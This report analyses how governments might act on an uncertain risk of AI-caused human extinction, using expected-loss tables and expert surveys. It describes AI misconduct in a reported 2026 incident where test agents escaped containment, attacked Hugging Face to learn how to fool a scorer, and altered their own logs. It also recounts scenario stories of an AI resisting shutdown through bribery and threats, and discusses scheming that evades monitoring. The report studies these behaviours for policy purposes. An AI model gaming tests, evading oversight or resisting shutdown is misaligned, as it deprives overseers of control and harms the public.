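# Acting on a small and uncertain risk of human extinction from AI

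## The decision and the example used throughout

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems, or people using them, had caused the death of every human being. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and some doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability. Governments make AI policy while this disagreement continues, and doing nothing is also a choice that affects their citizens.

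In practice, a few kinds of official make this decision, and none of them can wait until the researchers agree. A minister with a fixed budget decides how much of it goes to cyber defence, public health and the other services that would respond to a disaster. A regulator decides whether a company may release a new AI system, and on what conditions. An adviser tells a legislator whether a bill is worth supporting.

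Extinction is harder to plan for than a flood or a bank failure. Governments learn about floods from floods, but an extinction would leave nobody to hold the inquiry, and the fact that it has not happened yet is weak evidence about how likely it is. Expert estimates are no substitute for a record, because they differ by orders of magnitude. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried experts put it at 0.25. (An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it is the wider term.)

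Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, discusses what the International AI Safety Report of the same year calls the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to find out how those abilities affect society. A government that acts too early may lock in weak or misdirected rules, but if it waits too long, the systems may spread and the harm may be hard to undo. *Converging Risks* recommends asking, for any policy, what its makers would do if their view of AI turned out to be wrong.

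### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished measurable dangers from unmeasurable ones. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) illustrates the measurable kind with a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows that a nearly constant share will. The producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers, as he does with wages. Similarly, an insurer cannot tell which building will burn but can set a premium using records of many buildings. With a perfect die, anyone can work out the odds without any record of past throws.

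Knight's contrasting case is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He can calculate some parts of the plan, but the decision as a whole is so unusual that he has no set of similar cases to give him a frequency. Knight called measurable danger "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". He thought the manufacturer could still decide under uncertainty by making the best estimate he can, estimating how far to trust it, and acting on both. Knight also thought the difference was one of degree, with every gradation between a large class of similar buildings and a decision without precedent.

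The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew the line in much the same place. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that roulette was not uncertain at all, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as though they had multiplied every advantage and drawback by its probability and added up the results. Europe was at war within three years of the article, which shows that a danger can be near even when nobody can attach a number to it.

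Extinction from AI lies close to the manufacturer's end of Knight's scale. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the event is too unlike anything in the past for experience to yield its odds. Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also uses a die to make a similar point. Suppose you have seen only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, going by the faces you have seen, or at one in six, counting only the star you know is there. It could be as high as four in six, since all three hidden faces may have stars. Each figure is the answer to a slightly different question, and more practice at throwing would not reconcile them, because you lack knowledge of the hidden faces.

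Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about extinction from AI is of this sort, and comes from ignorance rather than chance. He contrasts it with break-ins to computer systems, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, although plenty of ignorance remains there too. The minister may therefore have usable figures for one AI danger and almost none for another.

The harder situation is now called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty: the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would give them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, also includes disputes over how to value the outcomes. Those disputes matter here because people who agreed on the chance of extinction could still disagree about how much present income to give up to reduce it. *Dark Speculation (2025)* argues that advanced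 AI is worse than a Knightian problem. Knight's manufacturer at least knows what success and failure would look like. With AI, on this argument, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and a probability has little meaning when the outcomes themselves are in doubt. This is a fair warning about any list of disasters, but it does not excuse an official from preparing for the ones already identified.

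### What a hedge does

A hedge is a precaution against a bad outcome that a person does not expect but cannot rule out. Fire insurance is a common example. A homeowner pays a modest premium each year and in most years gets nothing back, but does not consider the money wasted, because the insurer would pay for a new house if the old one burned down.

The insurance policy changes who pays for a fire, but not how likely the fire is or how much damage it does. Replacing the old wiring makes a fire less likely. Alarms and fire doors don't, but they limit the harm by giving the family time to get out and keeping the flames to one room. Money spent on lowering the chance of an event may therefore do nothing to reduce its damage, and vice versa.

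A partial hedge is a policy that costs much less than full prevention and protects against some of the bad outcomes, or against part of their damage. Examples include spare equipment for the power grid, offline copies of hospital records, and a plan for making vaccines quickly. All three would be useful after an attack or an outbreak, whether or not AI was involved. Restriction means limits on developing or releasing AI systems, from licensing to a complete halt, and its main purpose is to prevent the event.

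The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security work in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people or systems that might do harm, including their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weak points that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting damage. The formula separates preventing a disaster from limiting its damage. For example, stronger locks on an AI company's servers make a disaster less likely by reducing vulnerability, while a stockpile of medicine reduces the consequence once a disaster has begun.

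Insurance also depends on many owners paying in and only a few houses burning in any year. If every house burned on the same night, the premiums would not cover the claims, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. People disagree sharply about whether broader resilience measures escape this limit or whether half measures fail in the very case they fear most.

### Three views of the danger

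Some people think that building much more capable AI will probably lead to catastrophe. They argue first that AI is improving quickly, especially at writing software. Because AI systems are themselves software, those that program well could do more of the work of building their successors, which would speed up progress. They also argue that a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. If it were also far more capable than the people in charge of it, they might be unable to stop it, even if they had built it with good intentions. Measured trends support the early steps of this argument. The step about goals depends more on philosophical reasoning about how capable agents would behave, and much of the disagreement is about how far to trust such reasoning. Someone who finds every step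 probable will expect extinction and have little interest in measures that only reduce the harm from smaller disasters.

Others expect serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or a local outbreak of disease, and regard extinction as possible without calling it likely. A person can hold this view and still want governments to treat extinction as urgent. The best-known document on the subject, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023), calls only for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The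 statement contains no probability and no policy, so a signatory might have put the risk at one in two or one in a thousand, and might have favoured anything from more research to a halt. The signatures are good evidence that prominent experts took the danger seriously in 2023, but not of how large they thought it was. The headline of the press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the text that people had signed.

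On the third view, AI is a normal technology whose harms people can manage. The phrase "normal technology" comes from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with steam and electricity, which had large effects over decades as firms and governments reorganised to use them. People who hold this view still worry about systems that pass a trial and then fail in a real hospital or power station, staff who trust a machine's answer too readily, and criminals who can now do what once took an expert. They see these as problems for inspectors, courts and safety engineers, much as the harms of earlier technologies were. They put little weight on the possibility that an AI system escapes everyone's control, and they suspect that planning for it will draw money and attention away from harms that are easier to foresee.

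The Federation of American Scientists also sorts opinion into three camps, but it does so by where people think the technology is heading, and its camps do not match these views. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and that the dangers are fraud, wasted investment and systems that do not work. The "normal technology" camp thinks much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that increasingly act on their own and may come to exceed human abilities. It includes both people who think extinction is probable and people who think its chance is low or highly uncertain but still enough to make it a top priority. The difference matters a great deal to a minister, since the first group may demand a halt while the second would settle for precautions. The report's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is relevant when weighing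 the report's recommendations. The report presents each camp's best reasons and identifies some measures that more than one camp could support, including better testing of AI systems and more technical staff in government.

### An invented country

Numbers make the choice easier to follow, but the real ones are in dispute, so this report uses an invented country with 100 million people and a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) of $6 trillion. Its government sets the value of a statistical life at $6 million. That is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. At that rate, the government counts extinction as a loss of $600 trillion. This includes only the country's own people, as a national finance ministry's estimate probably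 would.

Two bad things can happen over the planning period. One is a survivable disaster, which here covers both serious harm and global catastrophe (an event that kills at least tens of millions of people but leaves survivors who can rebuild). It has a 20% chance of happening and would cost $2 trillion. The other is extinction, which has a probability p that the minister's advisers cannot agree on.

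The government has three options.

| Option | Cost | Damage if a survivable disaster occurs | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing | $2 trillion | p |
| Partial hedge | $0.1 trillion | Half as much | p |
| Restriction | $3 trillion | Half as much | Half of p |

None of the options changes the 20%. The partial hedge funds preparations that make a disaster less damaging, but it does not change p. Restriction reduces the damage by the same amount and also halves p, but it costs thirty times as much.

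The example makes the minister's decision easier than it would be in reality. It includes only two disasters, though *Dark Speculation* would dispute that anyone could list every possible disaster. The 20% is also an assumption, but it is easier to defend than any single value of p because at least some of the harms behind it leave records that analysts can study. The example favours restriction by assuming that it halves the chance of human extinction. A country of this size could hardly do that alone, so its rules would have to reach the companies that matter or other governments would have to adopt similar ones. The example also favours the partial hedge by assuming that its preparations work as planned when needed.

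## Separate extinction from catastrophe and from serious harm

Before comparing her three options, the minister should write down which outcomes she wants each to address. Public debate about AI is not much help here. People often quote a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two advisers who both say 10% may therefore be talking about different events.

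A global catastrophe could kill almost everyone without causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They started with the hypothesis that it couldn't, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Setting off all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors too. Either event would be a catastrophe far worse than any war or plague on record.

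The team still could not rule out extinction. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, though an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very potent greenhouse gases, made in large enough amounts, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature on every suspected cause, similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

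### The most likely outcome and the expected loss

Someone who says "I expect serious harm, not extinction" is describing only the outcome they think most likely. They could honestly say this while putting the chance of extinction at one in five or at one in a million, and those two beliefs call for very different preparations. So although the expectation is reasonable, it isn't enough by itself to justify planning only for serious harm, as people sometimes suggest.

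In the invented country, the most likely outcome is that neither disaster happens. The chance of this is 79% if p is 1% and the two disasters can't both occur. A minister who prepared only for the most likely outcome would not buy even the partial hedge. Wood and colleagues (2023), writing about climate change, note that the greatest risks often come from hazards that are not the most likely, and that planners in many fields therefore also consider the worst that could happen.

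One way to account for every outcome is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying each outcome's loss by its probability and adding the results. The survivable disaster contributes 20% of $2 trillion, or $0.4 trillion. Extinction contributes p times $600 trillion.

| Value of p | Expected loss from a survivable disaster | Expected loss from extinction | Total | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
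| 1% | $0.4 trillion | $6 trillion | $6.4 trillion | 94% |
| 0.1% | $0.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $1 trillion | 60% |
| 0.01% | $0.4 trillion | $0.06 trillion | $0.46 trillion | 13% |

At p = 0.1%, the minister thinks extinction is 200 times less likely than a survivable disaster, but extinction still accounts for most of the expected loss. The two contribute equally when p is about one in 1,500.

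The obvious objection is that the total now depends on p, the one number nobody can check. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% adds $5.4 trillion, more than thirteen times the whole expected loss from survivable disasters. An adviser who wanted a larger or smaller budget could justify it by adjusting p, without making any arithmetic error.

This objection is right about the total, and the minister should not set a budget by it. The calculation does establish something more modest. To leave extinction out of her plans on the ground that it adds little to the expected loss, she needs a reason to think p is well below one in 1,500. That is a much stronger claim than "unlikely", and a person who merely expects serious harm has not made it. (Some people reject the whole practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses, which is a dispute about the choice of decision rule.)

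### Five routes to extinction

Nobody can check p directly, but officials can examine the chain of events behind someone's estimate of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that warnings about extinction from AI are mostly vague, and that few writers explain step by step how present systems could lead to a catastrophe. If those steps are written down, officials can ask which have already happened and who would notice the next one.

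*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that involve AI and kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, who. The five classes are unintentional killing and killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Every such event fits at least one class, and the taxonomy assigns an event that fits several to the first of them. The paper illustrates each class with a story. It matters to policymakers whether smaller harms come first in a story, because those would give people a warning and perhaps time to act.

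In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and take over most work, until machines are the main producers and customers. Solar panels and other equipment for machines eventually earn more than crops, and people starve. The harm builds up over years, so there would be plenty to observe, but the early stages look like progress because the economy improves and many people benefit. By the time food runs short, people have lost the income and political power needed to change course.

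The story about states begins with governments handing the defence of their borders to fleets of drones, which strike back automatically when an enemy crosses a set line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop look weak to their own citizens. The conflict starts with small clashes, and the machines keep fighting even as the people behind them die out. In the real world, Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that military AI leaves commanders less time for judgement, and treats its use in nuclear command and communications as the most serious long-term danger. With nuclear weapons, the first visible mistake could be the catastrophe itself, so governments could not count on smaller mistakes to warn them.

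Critch and Tsimerman's example of an institution is a robotics company that has grown strong enough to fight its own government. It secretly develops a pathogen, along with a vaccine for its staff, and releases the pathogen hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. Officials would see the political crisis and the fighting long beforehand, but not the weapon until the company used it.

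A small group who want humanity dead would give even less warning. In this story, they rehearse their attack in a realistic simulation, with help from AI systems, until they have removed every fault in the plan. Real plots often go wrong in ways that alert the police, but these plotters make all their mistakes inside the simulation. The public might notice that simulated atrocities were becoming more popular online, but that would hardly identify the few people planning a real attack.

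In the last story, a social media AI tries to stop anyone from switching it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more capable system, and together the two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A war kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors live comfortably until the machines no longer need them. Great harm does precede extinction here, but people have already lost control by the time the harm starts.

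These are stories without probabilities, and they cannot show that any route is likely. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman include the deaths of "almost all" humans, so some of their endings could be global catastrophes with survivors who rebuild.

Vermeer would dispute the first story. In Scientific American, he argues that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical means, hide its actions while getting people to help it, and be able to keep operating without people. Part of the disagreement comes from the scope of his study, which covered nuclear war, disease and climate change, but not machines slowly taking over farmland. His four conditions are a useful checklist for deliberate attacks, but an official who watched only for those conditions would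 miss the gradual route to extinction.

### Sudden and accumulating risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction about how a disaster develops in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls a risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event could cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and kills people to stop them switching it off and to turn their bodies into paperclips. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller disruptions could weaken society over time until a trigger caused a collapse it could not recover from.

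Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through household devices, and governments watch almost everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggle to organise a response among people who no longer trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

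Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her scenario is not extinction, since people have survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but it does not explain how the collapse would kill everyone. Her scenario is better described as a global catastrophe, or as an existential catastrophe short of extinction if the survivors never recovered. A critic might also object that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real, but sees it as a reason to build better monitoring, which she accepts would take a lot of work.

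The distinction affects which institutions a government needs. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) argues that extinction itself could come by either route, with humanity losing all power and dying out quickly, through a rogue AI, or more slowly, as people hand over one function after another.

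### Whether small harms foretell large ones

Some people see harmful AI incidents mounting up and infer that extinction is coming. Others note that nothing close to a global catastrophe has happened and infer that the danger is imaginary.

Engineers can estimate the size of a rare flood from records of ordinary ones because the same rain and river produce both. This method works for AI only to the extent that small and large events have the same causes. Frequent break-ins at hospitals are good evidence about the chance of a worse break-in, but weak evidence about whether anyone could spread a disease to every isolated community on Earth.

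An incident in July 2026 is a good test of the inference. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The attack harmed computer systems and data at Hugging Face and several other services. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had breached the company until about a week later. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

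The agents' aim was much less dramatic than their methods. They had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

The incident is strong evidence about control. One of the world's leading AI developers lost control of its own systems and failed to notice. The agents cooperated and hid their tracks for a test score, so a system does not need a grand ambition to do these things. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent a repeat. Control may improve, because the models were running without the safeguards that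 OpenAI puts on its public products, and OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents went some way towards meeting one of Vermeer's four conditions, hiding their actions. They did not meet the other three, because they had no aim of killing anyone, did not control weapons or factories, and depended on computers that people ran. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The July incident does not overturn that judgement, because people traced the attack and tightened the controls afterwards.

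The incident should still change some estimates of p. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only route to extinction is a deliberate attack by an AI system and that the attack needs all four conditions. The probability of extinction is then the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on through the fourth. If an adviser decided after July that AI systems were twice as likely as he had thought to hide their actions for long enough, and changed nothing else, his p would double. In the invented country, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% would add $0.6 trillion to the expected loss, more than survivable disasters contribute in total. But he would need a source other than the incident for the 0.1% he started with.

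Whether the lack of a catastrophe suggests a lack of danger depends on how the extinction would happen. If AI-controlled forces were likely to blunder into a world war, there would probably be smaller clashes first, so a long peace would be reassuring. But if a group rehearsed its attack in a simulation, the world would look peaceful until the attack began. Business Today, summarizing an analysis by MIT Technology Review, describes the same split among the Review's contributors. One sees no realistic path from present systems to the death of everyone. Another replies that some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible as AI has improved.

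### Narrow measures against measurable risks

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, begins his list of possible disasters from the other end, by imagining that the next decade has gone very badly and asking what happened. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), a personal essay, he describes several families of bad outcomes, which can overlap:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
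- AI systems take power from humans or cause them mass harm.
- A few people use AI to gain lasting control of a democratic country.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- A "hot mess" of many smaller failures combines into a disaster with no single cause.

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship could be another, even if everyone survived it, and a policy that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other.

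Barak thinks the hot mess is the most likely way for things to go badly. He compares it with the start of the First World War, when none of the parties intended a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists use it in an attack that does significant but limited damage. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and national security agencies. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and one of them strikes first.

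A badly chosen restriction helps cause that disaster, which partly explains Barak's view of policy. Measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, limiting the best AI systems to a few trusted organisations might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also give those organisations a great deal of power. Barak therefore wants restrictions that target specific, measurable risks, and is wary of broad ones based on hypothetical risks. He favours screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early, and helping small organisations such as hospitals defend their computers. Officials can tell whether these measures are working, and most would be useful even if AI progress stalled. He does not rule out a pause in AI development, provided other countries could verify it.

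The main reply is that some routes may produce nothing measurable in time. Barak expects warning signs before an AI takeover, because today's models mostly fail in ways connected with their assigned task rather than by secretly pursuing another goal. The July incident fits that description, since the agents were trying to pass their test. But he acknowledges that scheming could emerge as models improve, and that it will become harder to test for as they get better at recognising their situation. He proposes monitoring models throughout training, so that developers can catch scheming before a model is good at hiding it. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody looking at the right moment, and OpenAI's monitoring missed hundreds of agents that were not focused on deceiving people.

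Barak's preference is a good guide to what a government should do first, because a measure with a visible effect is easier to justify and correct. It is less convincing as a limit on what a government should ever do, because a minister who acted only on measurable risks would in practice be treating p as zero without evidence that it is.

### A template for the minister

The minister can put all this in a one-page table, with a row for each outcome and route that she wants a policy to cover. In the column for early signs, she should separate signs that would be a warning from signs that people have already seen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes this distinction from intelligence work, where an "indicator" is a possible sign of a coming threat and an "indication" is documented evidence of it. The entries below are examples.

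| Outcome | Route | Early signs | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Criminals use AI to attack hospital computers | Indicator: more frequent and more capable attacks. Indication: break-ins already on record | Staff can restore the systems, but not the lives lost |
| Global catastrophe | Automated forces turn a clash between states into a major war | Indicator: small clashes that no commander ordered. With nuclear weapons, perhaps none | Survivors could rebuild, slowly |
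| Existential catastrophe without extinction | A small group uses AI to take permanent power | Indicator: courts and legislatures lose the ability to check what the group does | Possible early on, very difficult later |
| Extinction | Machines gradually displace people from the economy | Indicator: people's share of income and political power keeps falling | Possible early on, impossible at the end |
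| Extinction | An AI system hides its aims until it can act on them | Indicator: deception in tests. Indication: agents altered their own records in July 2026, to fool a scorer | Possible only before it acts |

Waiting for a warning sign works only if the sign would appear while people could still reverse the damage. If the minister cannot name such a sign, she has to decide whether to act without waiting for one.

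The template also makes disagreements about p easier to follow. If the extinction rows do not overlap, an adviser can assign a probability to each route and add up the probabilities. Two advisers whose totals are far apart may then find that they agree about most rows and disagree about only one.

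## Judge what the probability estimates can bear

An adviser filling in the extinction rows of the template will probably want to use an estimate from someone better informed. Forecasters, AI researchers and well-known individuals have published estimates ranging from well below 1% to about 50%. Many of these estimates are for different events over different periods, so the adviser first has to find out what each one refers to.

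### Forecasters and researchers

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have trained in prediction and done well at it, spent months estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert said 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of that group said 1% or less.

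The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from broad differences in worldview, beyond AI, so more debate is unlikely to give the minister an agreed figure. The answers are also four years old, and AI has improved a lot since.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked its regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that the Greek site Insider.gr carried in September, called the institute's polling the best attempt it knew of. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was that nobody knows and it probably won't, but the chances are still worryingly high. The institute's question covers global catastrophes as well as extinction, so its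 results can't be used as estimates of p.

Some of the panel's questions need even more care. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" path of progress. The average answer was 23%, which is a forecast of what colleagues will say. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress and later reworded it.

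The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake.

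AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The essayist Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

The question has no deadline, and it combines extinction with another outcome. A researcher who answered 10% might think extinction accounts for nearly all of that, or for almost none of it. In this report's terms, the survey measures existential risk, so each answer is only an upper limit on that respondent's estimate of extinction risk.

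The low response rate is another problem, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. AI Impacts checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group could still have replied more often. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people have underrated the survey's methods because they misunderstood them. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found researchers' addresses.

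The wording of the questions may matter more than any of this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question, and other answers in the latest survey also raise concerns about wording. Researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Researchers whose answers change that much with the wording may not have a settled view about extinction either.

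### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

Three estimates from individuals attracted attention in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from today's models low. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes his deadline to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

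Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said in the interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He was accepting the figure as plausible, which is a weaker claim than offering his own estimate.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time horizon. It also says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

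Irving was speaking in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade says its interviewees are not a representative sample. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed to be interviewed were mostly people with something to say.

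| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters at 1% or less |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
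| Hinton, 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |

### The case against using the numbers

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", according to Gulf News, though he still wants governments to regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for ignoring such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if a government restricts what people may do because of a probability, it should be able to tell them where the probability came from. A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to past cases, a theory or a good record of earlier predictions, but in their view none of these is available for extinction from AI.

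Estimating probabilities from past cases works well for car insurance, where choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20%. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock thinks the method can be applied much more widely. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but he suggests a Greek exit could have been compared with failed negotiations, or with countries leaving other international agreements. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

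A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

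The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has been right about many elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the prediction, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting aliens. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check, and nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Their most original point is that even an excellent record may hide a serious fault in how someone forecasts rare events.

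### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different and very large set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

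That depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

F and G differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens for one event in a hundred. F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about 0.0025 on those events and 0.000025 over all events. Luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average score over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). The test needs something like 100 million forecasts to bring this error down to about 0.00003, roughly the size of F's advantage. Under the Brier score, F's advantage over all events is only about 0.0000003, so the test needs about a trillion forecasts.

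The number of forecasts the test needs grows quickly as G's floor falls. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% would multiply that number by 10,000 under the logarithmic score and by a million under the Brier score.

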